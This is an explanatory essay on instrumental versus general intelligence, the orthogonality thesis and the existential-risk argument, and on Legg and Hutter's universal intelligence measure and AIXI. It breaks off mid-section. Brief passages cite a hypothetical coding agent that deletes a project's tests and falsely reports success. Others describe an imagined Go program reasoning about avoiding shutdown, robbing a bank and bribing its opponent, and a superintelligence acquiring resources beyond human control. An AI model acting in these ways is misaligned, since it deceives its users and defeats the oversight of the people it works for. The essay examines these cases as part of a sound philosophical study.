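# General and instrumental intelligence: what the difference is, how intelligence might be measured, and what follows for arguments about superintelligent AI

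## What is at stake in defining intelligence?

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to many animals and, since the mid-twentieth century, to machines. The word usually has something to do with learning, reasoning or solving problems, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) cites a survey by Monett and Lewis that found hundreds of definitions.

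Two meanings of "intelligence" matter most for debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding effective means to any given goal. General intelligence is a human-like ability across many domains, and on some accounts it includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. For many purposes there is no need to choose between these meanings, but the choice matters for a well-known argument that very intelligent machines could cause human extinction, because the word "intelligence" appears in both its claim about how powerful such machines would be and its claim about what goals they could have.

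### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is anything, such as a person or a chess program, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. It is harder to decide whether something has goals, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, settles for an informal test. By this test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, making ice cream is one of its goals.

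A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone feels a drive to do it, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they care about. Bostrom deliberately chooses odd examples of what a machine's only final goal might be: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, or maximizing the total number of paperclips.

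Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, it also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the sum, over all the outcomes $o$ that might follow, of the probability of the outcome times its utility:

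$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a delivery program must choose between two routes for sending a parcel across a city. On the motorway, the parcel has a 0.8 probability of arriving in the morning and a 0.2 probability of arriving a day late because of a traffic jam. On the back roads, it is certain to arrive in the afternoon. The program's utility function assigns 100 to a morning arrival, 70 to an afternoon arrival and 0 to a day's delay.

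- Motorway: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
- Back roads: 1 × 70 = 70

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the motorway. Suppose a saboteur faces the same choice with the same probabilities, but assigns 100 to a day's delay, 30 to an afternoon arrival and 0 to a morning arrival. For the saboteur, the motorway is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the back roads 30, so the saboteur takes the back roads. Both agents know the same facts and calculate equally well. They differ only in the values they assign to the outcomes, and neither could tell from the calculation if those values were wrong.

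Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that this theory is normative. It describes how a rational agent should choose, but people often choose differently. The theory also idealises machines. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that AI research has in many ways been about building machines that maximise expected utility. But Armstrong notes that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function that an engineer could remove and replace.

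### The argument for existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, rather than at one task such as chess. Writers differ on the exact standard. Armstrong, who uses the term "human level AI", requires the machine to do any task at least as well as an average human, perhaps counting only tasks that can be done over the internet, so that it doesn't need a robot body. It would have to compose ironic limericks, for example, and shop for the best deal on Halloween costumes. His "superhuman AI" would outdo the best human at all or almost all tasks.

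Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that machines might surpass human intelligence to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could presumably design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention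 people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

On British television in 1962, B. V. Bowden dismissed the idea of building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He suggested that the ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's estimated value to the world of at least £100 billion, "although the sign is uncertain". He believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he also thought it might make the human race redundant.

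That second possibility is an existential risk, which in this debate usually means a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon distinguish it from the wider class of catastrophic risks, which also includes very large and lasting damage that humanity would survive.

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known modern form and characterised intelligence in two ways. In his popular book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Müller and Cannon quote, he defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition specifies a level of performance relative to humans and a range of domains. Bostrom leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. His definition is close to Good's, which covers every intellectual activity.

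In his 2012 paper, by contrast, Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly the "capacity for instrumental reasoning", which he explains as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition describes a type of ability and sets no threshold. He distinguishes it from rationality in any richer sense, using an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that such a man need not be unintelligent, since he might plan flawlessly around his strange preference.

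The 2012 paper is also the source of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that possible agents can lie more or less anywhere on it. An extremely intelligent agent could therefore be a paperclip maximiser or a philanthropist. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal.

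Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and others are so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He therefore argues for a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Most of what people have found alarming in the thesis still holds under this restriction. Armstrong, too, is uneasy about the word "intelligence" and thinks "efficiency" would be better, though he keeps the established term.

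Müller and Cannon put the pieces together into an argument with two premises, which in plain words runs as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it (the "singularity claim").
2. An agent of any level of intelligence can have any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The argument needs each premise. If the singularity claim were false, people could switch off or correct a machine whose goals they disliked. And if high intelligence always brought good goals, a machine beyond human control might be nothing to fear. Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi could threaten people. Computing power, energy and raw materials help with almost any final goal, he reasons, so the machine would have an instrumental reason to acquire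 as much of them as it could, at the expense of the people using them.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Validity fails when a word changes meaning between premises, which can be hard to notice because readers naturally take each sentence in whatever sense makes it sound right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap, describes an example. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about how evidence confirms hypotheses together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other, which is absurd. Carnap traced the problem to two meanings of "confirm". Some of the assumptions were about evidence that leaves a hypothesis's probability above some threshold, and others were about evidence that raises its probability. A medical test that raises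 the chance of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent makes the disease more likely, but it is still unlikely. Once Carnap separated the two meanings, the absurd conclusion no longer followed.

The argument for existential risk is valid only if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, and Müller and Cannon charge that it does not.

### Why definitions are useful or not, and seldom true or false

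Carnap used the term explication for replacing a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one fit for scientific work (the explicatum). Because the everyday concept is inexact, it does not determine a single correct replacement, so Carnap did not think that questions like "What is intelligence really?" have one correct answer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes his remark that asking whether a proposed replacement is right or wrong "makes no good sense". One can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals.

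Wang makes a related distinction between dictionary and working definitions. A dictionary definition summarises how people currently use a word, so it can be wrong about that usage. A working definition is a proposal for how to use the word from now on, usually for a particular project, so it makes sense to judge it by how useful it would be. Carnap listed four criteria for judging such proposals, and Wang and Chen both apply them to definitions of intelligence.

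The first is similarity to ordinary use. The match can be loose. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, and this improved biology. Chen illustrates the limit with a definition of intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and easy to test but unrelated to what anyone means by the word. Wang argues that a definition fails if it does not apply to a normal human being. It also fails if it depends on specifically human traits, since animals and machines would then be unintelligent by definition, or if it is so broad that a program for sorting lists counts as intelligent.

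An exact definition of intelligence can't rely on words as unclear as "intelligence" itself. Wang's examples are "mind", "thinking" and "consciousness", which would be at least as hard to define. Formal definitions are more exact, although people still disagree about how to apply even the axioms of probability. Chen adds that definitions used to compare people with machines should use terms that mean the same for both. "Arithmetic calculation" meets this requirement, but "memory" does not, because "adding more memory" makes sense for a computer and not for a person.

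A fruitful concept is one that enters into many general laws. Carnap's standard example is temperature. People began with "warm", moved on to "warmer than" and ended with a number of degrees, which turned out to figure in a great deal of physics. But an exact measure doesn't guarantee that a concept is fruitful. Carnap also mentions psychological quantities that researchers specified exactly, by describing the tests for them, and later dropped because the scores had no lawful connection with anything else. Chen's two practical checks are that researchers must have the resources to run the test, and that whoever does better on it should also tend to do better in similar situations outside it. Wang takes an engineer's view and wants a definition that helps with design decisions when building an AI system.

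Simplicity comes last, and Carnap let it decide only between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

The criteria can conflict. Chen observes that defining intelligence as speed at solving 1,000 equations would be simple and exact, but far from the everyday notion. Defining it as whatever IQ tests measure has served psychology well, in Chen's view, but leaves out dogs, infants and anyone who cannot communicate with the tester. Wang accepts that the final choice is a weighted sum and that each researcher sets the weights subjectively. Chen is stricter and rejects any definition that does very badly on even one criterion. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", while Chen prefers a combination of predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. The four criteria therefore help researchers reject bad definitions,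 but careful researchers who apply them all can still disagree about which definition is best.

In 2012, Bostrom said that he focused on instrumental rationality because it is the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. This appeal to fruitfulness is reasonable, because a powerful system could do great harm whether or not a philosopher would call it fully rational.

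Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with a more precise one is "to change the subject" and leaves the original philosophical problem unsolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once stated precisely. Strawson's objection has some force in debates about superintelligence. Someone who fears machines "more intelligent than us" may have the everyday notion in mind, and a proof about instrumental reasoning is relevant to that fear only if the fear was about instrumental reasoning. A writer can avoid this difficulty by stipulating a meaning, but must then use it in every premise and check that each premise is still believable in that sense.

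Carnap noticed that contemporaries who attacked one another's definitions of "probability" were often not trying to define the same thing. In Chen's account, the everyday word covered two notions, the degree to which evidence supports a statement and the frequency of an event in the long run, and Carnap held that no broader concept includes both. If "intelligence" is like "probability" in this way, no single definition will turn out to be the best, and one has to ask which notion each claim about intelligent machines is about.

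## How does general intelligence differ from instrumental intelligence?

According to Müller and Cannon, an agent with general intelligence can change its mind about what matters to a problem and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, while instrumental intelligence includes neither ability.

### The chess game and the battlefield

An agent's frame is the set of considerations it treats as relevant to a problem. A chess program's frame contains little more than the positions of the pieces and the legal moves. The program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what chess pieces look like. An adult playing against a young child can use a wider frame. The adult may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A losing move is a blunder if the only goal is to win, but it may be the best move for that purpose. The adult may also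 remember something more important and feel obliged to stop playing.

Müller and Cannon also illustrate the difference by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. He has to think about many things, including how to survive, but always in service of those orders, and his problem of fighting and staying alive remains roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what is important. She may even decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that describing both as just solving problems misses the difference between doing well within one frame and moving between different frames.

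They think it plausible that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Like the soldier, the general must find effective means in each part of the battle, but the general must also decide which parts matter. They also suggest that notions of intelligence may lie on a continuum, from strictly instrumental ones, through ones that allow some widening of the frame, to ones that allow an agent to consider its goals without limit.

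The general illustrates changing frames better than she illustrates questioning goals. When she gives up a battle, she is still trying to win the war, so she has revised an instrumental goal and kept her final one. She would be questioning her final goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning. The adult at the chessboard is harder to classify, because if the adult only ever wanted a pleasant afternoon, letting the child win is a better means to the same end.

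Müller and Cannon give a clear example of reflection on a final goal. They say that a human brought up to care about counting grains of sand could think about this goal and revise it. The example is hypothetical, but they base the claim on the everyday observation that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

### The frame problem

The word "frame" comes from a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when AI researchers were trying to represent actions in mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program that has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but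 the program can prove only that it is in the garden, because none of its rules establishes that an object keeps its colour when moved.

One remedy is to add a rule that moving things doesn't change their colour, and another that painting things doesn't change their position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a programmer would need almost $M \times N$ of these rules for $M$ actions and $N$ properties. A robot with 50 actions in a world of 200 properties would need nearly 10,000. Researchers have since more or less solved this technical problem by finding ways to state the general assumption that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they changed.

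Philosophers saw a larger problem behind it. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard, for example, must update its record of where the cup is. It can ignore the room temperature and the teapot, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew nearly as much as a person could not practically check every stored fact each time it turned a motor.

It would be quicker to check only the relevant facts, but what is relevant depends on what the robot is doing. It needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer might write rules for recognising each situation, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a robot can recognise a situation only by picking out its relevant features, which requires recognising a broader situation, and so on without end. Fast search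 does not help either. A search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up.

Chess programs avoid the problem because everything that could be relevant in chess is known in advance. Critics of early AI therefore thought that success at chess was little evidence of how a machine would cope with open-ended situations. They were criticizing programs that store knowledge as explicit sentences, but some philosophers argue that neural networks face the problem too. People don't solve it perfectly either, so the ability to widen a frame comes in degrees. People often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players do.

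In each of these examples, "relevant" means relevant to some goal. The clear shelf matters to a cleaning robot but not to one making tea. A robot that always noticed everything relevant to making tea would have solved a very hard problem, but it would still have no reason to ask whether to make tea.

### Three meanings of "general"

To call an agent's intelligence "general" can mean that the agent has any of three abilities:

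- **Breadth:** it performs well across a wide range of tasks and environments.
- **Widening the frame:** it can notice that something it had left out of account bears on its goal.
- **Reflection on final goals:** it can ask whether what it pursues for its own sake is worth pursuing.

A chess engine, an ideal reward maximiser and a human adult have different combinations of these abilities.

| | Breadth | Widening the frame | Reflection on final goals |
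|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | No | No |
| Ideal reward maximiser | Any environment that a computer program could simulate | Not needed, since it considers every possibility from the start | No |
| Human adult | Many tasks | Yes, with mistakes | Sometimes |

The ideal reward maximiser is a theoretical agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to Armstrong, no other agent is more successful at reaching its goals, up to a constant, but no real computer could run it. AIXI doesn't solve the frame problem, because its unlimited computing power lets it consider everything instead of selecting what is relevant.

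Armstrong also notes that the method works for any utility function. A designer could reward AIXI for curing diseases or for spreading them, and it would pursue either goal with the same skill. Müller and Cannon point out that agents of this type cannot revise the reward function. AIXI is therefore as broad as any agent could be, yet it cannot reflect on its final goal.

The distinction between instrumental and general intelligence differs from the familiar one between narrow AI, which is good at one task, and broad AI, which is good at many. Müller and Cannon cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as an example of the instrumental notion. A machine could outdo people at every task it was given without considering whether any of them was worth doing. A person with few skills might still think carefully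 about how to live.

It is harder to say how closely the ability to widen a frame is tied to reflection on final goals. Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. It might work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. These thoughts go far beyond the board, but they are still about how to win. The thought that some things matter more than winning at Go is of a different kind. Müller and Cannon doubt that a system could be clever enough to think of the bribe and yet unable to think that winning might not matter.

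They may be right that the two abilities usually come together, as in people. But an agent that widens its frame still uses its goal to decide what is relevant, while an agent that reflects on its final goal questions the goal itself. However wide a Go program's frame becomes, a bank clerk's suffering is relevant to winning only if it affects the result of the game. A single continuum therefore seems too simple, because an agent could widen its frame a long way without getting any closer to questioning its final goal.

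### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Philosophers have long distinguished skill at achieving goals from good judgement about which goals to have. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* described cleverness as the ability to do what achieves the goal one has set. He considered cleverness praiseworthy if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. A clever but bad man may deliberate correctly and get exactly what he set out to get, and in doing so bring a great evil on himself.

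In Aristotle's account, practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true grasp of what is good for human beings. Müller and Cannon relate general to instrumental intelligence in much the same way, with the richer ability containing the simpler one.

Aristotle, however, thought that people get good ends from good character, not from becoming cleverer, and that they use practical wisdom to work out how to reach those ends. He held that wickedness makes people mistaken about what is worth aiming at, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also observed that young people can become excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because that takes long experience of particular situations. On this view, someone could keep getting better at reasoning without ever seeing that their goals were bad.

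### Hume and Kant on whether reason can judge ends

David Hume went further and denied that reason can judge ends at all. He held that reason discovers what is true and false. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, but desires do not represent anything, so reason cannot judge a desire unless it rests on a false belief. Hume concluded that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to this view, though the thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and Hume's claim was about reason and morality.

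Philosophers often call the view that practical reason is only about means "Humean", but Hume may not have held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants to drive to Memphis and takes the wrong road. For Hume, the driver's mistake is a false belief about the road, and the intention to take it is not itself unreasonable. Many interpreters conclude that he thought reason makes no demands on action, not even that people take the means to their ends.

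Instrumental rationality must include acting on what one knows. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who wants to live and knows that he can escape only through an open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. All his beliefs are true, but he is plainly irrational in the instrumental sense because he does not act on them.

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of rational requirement. A hypothetical imperative applies only to people who have a particular end. Someone who intends to study law in the United States should take the admission test, but this no longer applies if they give up the plan. A categorical imperative applies whatever a person's ends are. If someone is drowning nearby, you should help, whether or not doing so serves your ends. Kant compares a doctor who wants to cure a patient with a poisoner who wants to kill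 his victim. Each would be equally incoherent if he refused to take steps he thought necessary to his end. A purely instrumental standard therefore gives no reason to prefer the doctor, but Kant thought that the poisoner's end was itself contrary to reason.

Müller and Cannon's notion of general intelligence requires that an agent be able to reflect on its goals. It does not depend on Kant's further claim that reason contains a moral law that binds every rational agent.

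### Thin and broad rationality

The political scientist Jon Elster introduced a modern version of the distinction. According to Mongin's *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), Elster's thin theory of rationality builds on the economist's usual picture, in which people have preferences and choose among the options open to them. His broad theory also requires people's beliefs and preferences to be rational themselves.

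In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), the psychologist Keith Stanovich says that broad rationality includes criticizing the goals that instrumental reasoning would otherwise take as given. One way to do this is to compare first-order preferences, such as wanting a cigarette, with second-order preferences, such as wanting not to want one. Stanovich follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in calling consistency between them "rational integration". A smoker who is very good at getting cigarettes but wishes she didn't want them has poor rational integration despite her instrumental skill.

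To form a second-order preference, a person has to be able to consider a thought separately from what they believe or want. Stanovich calls this decoupling. In an interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he describes it as creating goals that one does not currently hold and reasoning hypothetically about them. An ambitious lawyer, for example, might imagine not caring about promotion and ask whether her life would be better. Stanovich also distinguishes the ability to do this from the motive to begin, so evidence that an agent can examine its goals does not show that it will.

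A person's goals can be open to criticism even when they fit together well. Progress Focused's *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016), a blog post, describes a politician who spreads fear to replace a democracy with a dictatorship. By the thin standard he may be rational, because his methods work. The post calls him irrational in a broader sense, because people flourish less under dictatorships than in democracies. But this gives him a reason to change course only if he cares about human flourishing, or if flourishing gives him a reason whether he cares or not. Unlike smokers who want to be rid of their craving, he may have no preference that favors change.

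### Could all intelligence be instrumental?

The politician's case is important because some writers, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, deny that reflection on goals is a separate type of intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He proposes to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces clear counterexamples.

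There is a good argument for this view. To decide whether one goal is better than another, an agent needs a criterion, and it seems that the criterion must come from something the agent already cares about. A surgeon who reflects on her career and moves to public health because she could save more lives there is still pursuing the goal of saving lives. The smoker who tries to lose her craving may be doing it for her health. Even someone who tries to make all their preferences consistent arguably has consistency as a goal. Described this way, reflecting on goals is means-end reasoning that serves a higher goal.

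In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) distinguishes intelligence, which means accepting a goal and optimising for it, from wisdom, which means questioning whether anyone should pursue the goal at all. He imagines a coding agent that is told to clean up a software project, deletes the project's tests along with other inconvenient files, and reports success. For Chang, the agent was intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but not wise enough to see what it should have left alone. He considers the objection that a more intelligent agent would have seen this, because it would have understood that its user wanted working software.

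Chang replies that more optimisation for a fixed objective does not give a system the authority to question the objective. He also appeals to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but this doesn't help much, because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at instrumental reasoning and so assumes the distinction Chang is trying to defend. The coding agent example doesn't settle the question either. If the agent's goal was to give its user what she wanted, it failed because it took too narrow a view of the task, and a wider view would have been enough. Chang admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

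The instrumental view faces a more serious difficulty. If every goal needs the support of a further goal, the chain either never ends or stops at a goal that no reasoning supports. Defenders usually accept that it stops. They can say that when people seem to reflect on their ultimate ends, they are finding out what they want most. Opponents think that people can also ask whether something is valuable, and that this is a different question from what they want. *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the disagreement with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. He ought to press it if reasons come only from desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable. Most people will prefer the second answer, but it is about what the madman has reason to do, so someone could accept it and still regard his intelligence as purely instrumental.

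To refute the view, one would need an agent that gave up a final goal as a result of reasoning that none of its existing goals supported. A change caused by a head injury would not count, because it involves no reasoning. Nor would a change made under threat, because it would serve the agent's existing goal of avoiding harm.

Suppose psychologists studied the person brought up to count grains of sand. They recorded everything she wanted, including what she wanted to want, and found that all of it favoured counting. She then heard an argument that other people's suffering matters more than sand, found it convincing and stopped counting. This would be a strong counterexample. Ordinary changes of mind are much weaker evidence, because most people have so many goals that another goal can nearly always explain the change.

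A defender might answer that she must have had a hidden goal all along, such as doing whatever is most worthwhile. Häggström answers this way about an imagined machine that maximises paperclips. If it abandoned paperclips for something worthier, he says, its real goal was to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. It would be a good answer if there were separate evidence of the hidden goal, for example in how she had behaved before she heard the argument. Without such evidence, a defender could give the same answer about any change of goal. No example could then refute "all intelligence is instrumental", because the claim would be a decision about how to use the word "instrumental".

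Even if Häggström is right that the human adult does not have an extra type of intelligence, the adult still differs from AIXI. The adult has goals about which goals to have and can use them to criticise the rest, while AIXI has only its reward. Anyone predicting what each would do would need to know about this difference.

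## Can success at reaching goals be turned into a formula for intelligence?

Measuring intelligence as success at reaching goals requires deciding how to count success and which goals and circumstances matter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) presents a formula that specifies both and gives any agent, human or machine, a single number, called its universal intelligence.

### Agents, environments and rewards

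The setting comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, after any history of the interaction. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.

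The formula depends only on an agent's policy, so a huge look-up table would score as highly as a clever algorithm that gave the same responses. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well a machine performs, regardless of how it works.

They use rewards because they can't assume that a machine would understand an instruction, any more than a dog would. Their example is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether there will be no heads, one head or two. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and always guessing "none" earns 25 cents. A good player would also keep track of the results and change strategy if the coins turned out to be biased.

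To compare agents over time, one has to decide how much early rewards matter compared with later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's success in an environment is then its expected total reward:

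$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}=\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right)\le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$. The coin game would qualify if the prize were ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. Always guessing "one" would then have a value of 0.5, and always guessing "none" a value of 0.25.

### Why environments need unequal weights

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer program could simulate and that keeps to the limit on rewards. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight in an average.

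Equal weights would be a problem even with a finite number of cases. Suppose a program sees the first two symbols of a sequence of three 0s and 1s and must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and for any first two symbols, such as 0, 0, one sequence continues with 0 and one with 1. If all eight count equally, a program that looks for patterns and a program that always guesses 0 are each right half the time.

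In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no search method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. One could therefore object to any measure of general intelligence on the grounds that no agent is better than another in general, only better suited to some problems.

The usual reply is that the theorems give all possible problems equal weight, and there is little reason to care about them equally. Most of them have no learnable pattern. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four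 numbers and gives 58 next.

This reply works, but it makes universal intelligence a measure of how well an agent is suited to mostly simple environments, so part of the objection stands. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The example from intelligence tests shows that people consider it intelligent to prefer simple patterns, not that the problems an agent will meet are simple.

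### The formula

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has high complexity, because the shortest way to produce it is usually to list its digits. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

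Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity $K(\mu)$ has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Universal intelligence is the sum, over the set $E$ of all the permitted environments, of weight times expected reward:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist does perfectly in one and badly in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

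| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

- Specialist: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575
- Generalist: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.525

The specialist gets the higher score because it is best in the environment that has the most weight, even though its unweighted average is 0.47 and the generalist's is 0.6.

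Real specialised systems usually have low universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would score very well in the environment that represents chess. But chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They compare it with a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it could exploit simple regularities in a great many environments, so its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's. A version that remembers two rounds instead of one should score higher still, and so should a version that also plans one move further ahead.

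A weighted average still doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, observe that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They recommend plotting success against difficulty, and count a system as more general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and its success rate then drops sharply. But by that standard alone, a system that could do only the very easiest tasks would look extremely general, so one also has to know how much the system can do.

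### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

No agent has a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser. AIXI starts with the same weights as the formula and treats them as the probabilities of being in each environment. Suppose it has a single move in the three-environment world. Going left earns a reward of 1 in environment A and nothing elsewhere, and going right earns 1 in B or C and nothing in A. Left is worth 1/2 and right is worth 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so AIXI goes left. In longer interactions, it also revises the probabilities after every observation and considers every way the future might unfold.

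AIXI ranks first partly because of how the score is defined. The score measures success in a weighted mixture of environments, and AIXI maximises success in that same mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore describes a close connection between this kind of optimality and the score as unsurprising.

AIXI would not necessarily do well in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, although it would do much worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. An agent with a high score can therefore learn almost anywhere, but it might be less useful on Earth than an agent that already knows about Earth.

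### How much depends on the reference machine?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. If the reference machine resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, then environments that involve lists have short programs and get more weight. If it resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules, then rule-based environments get more weight.

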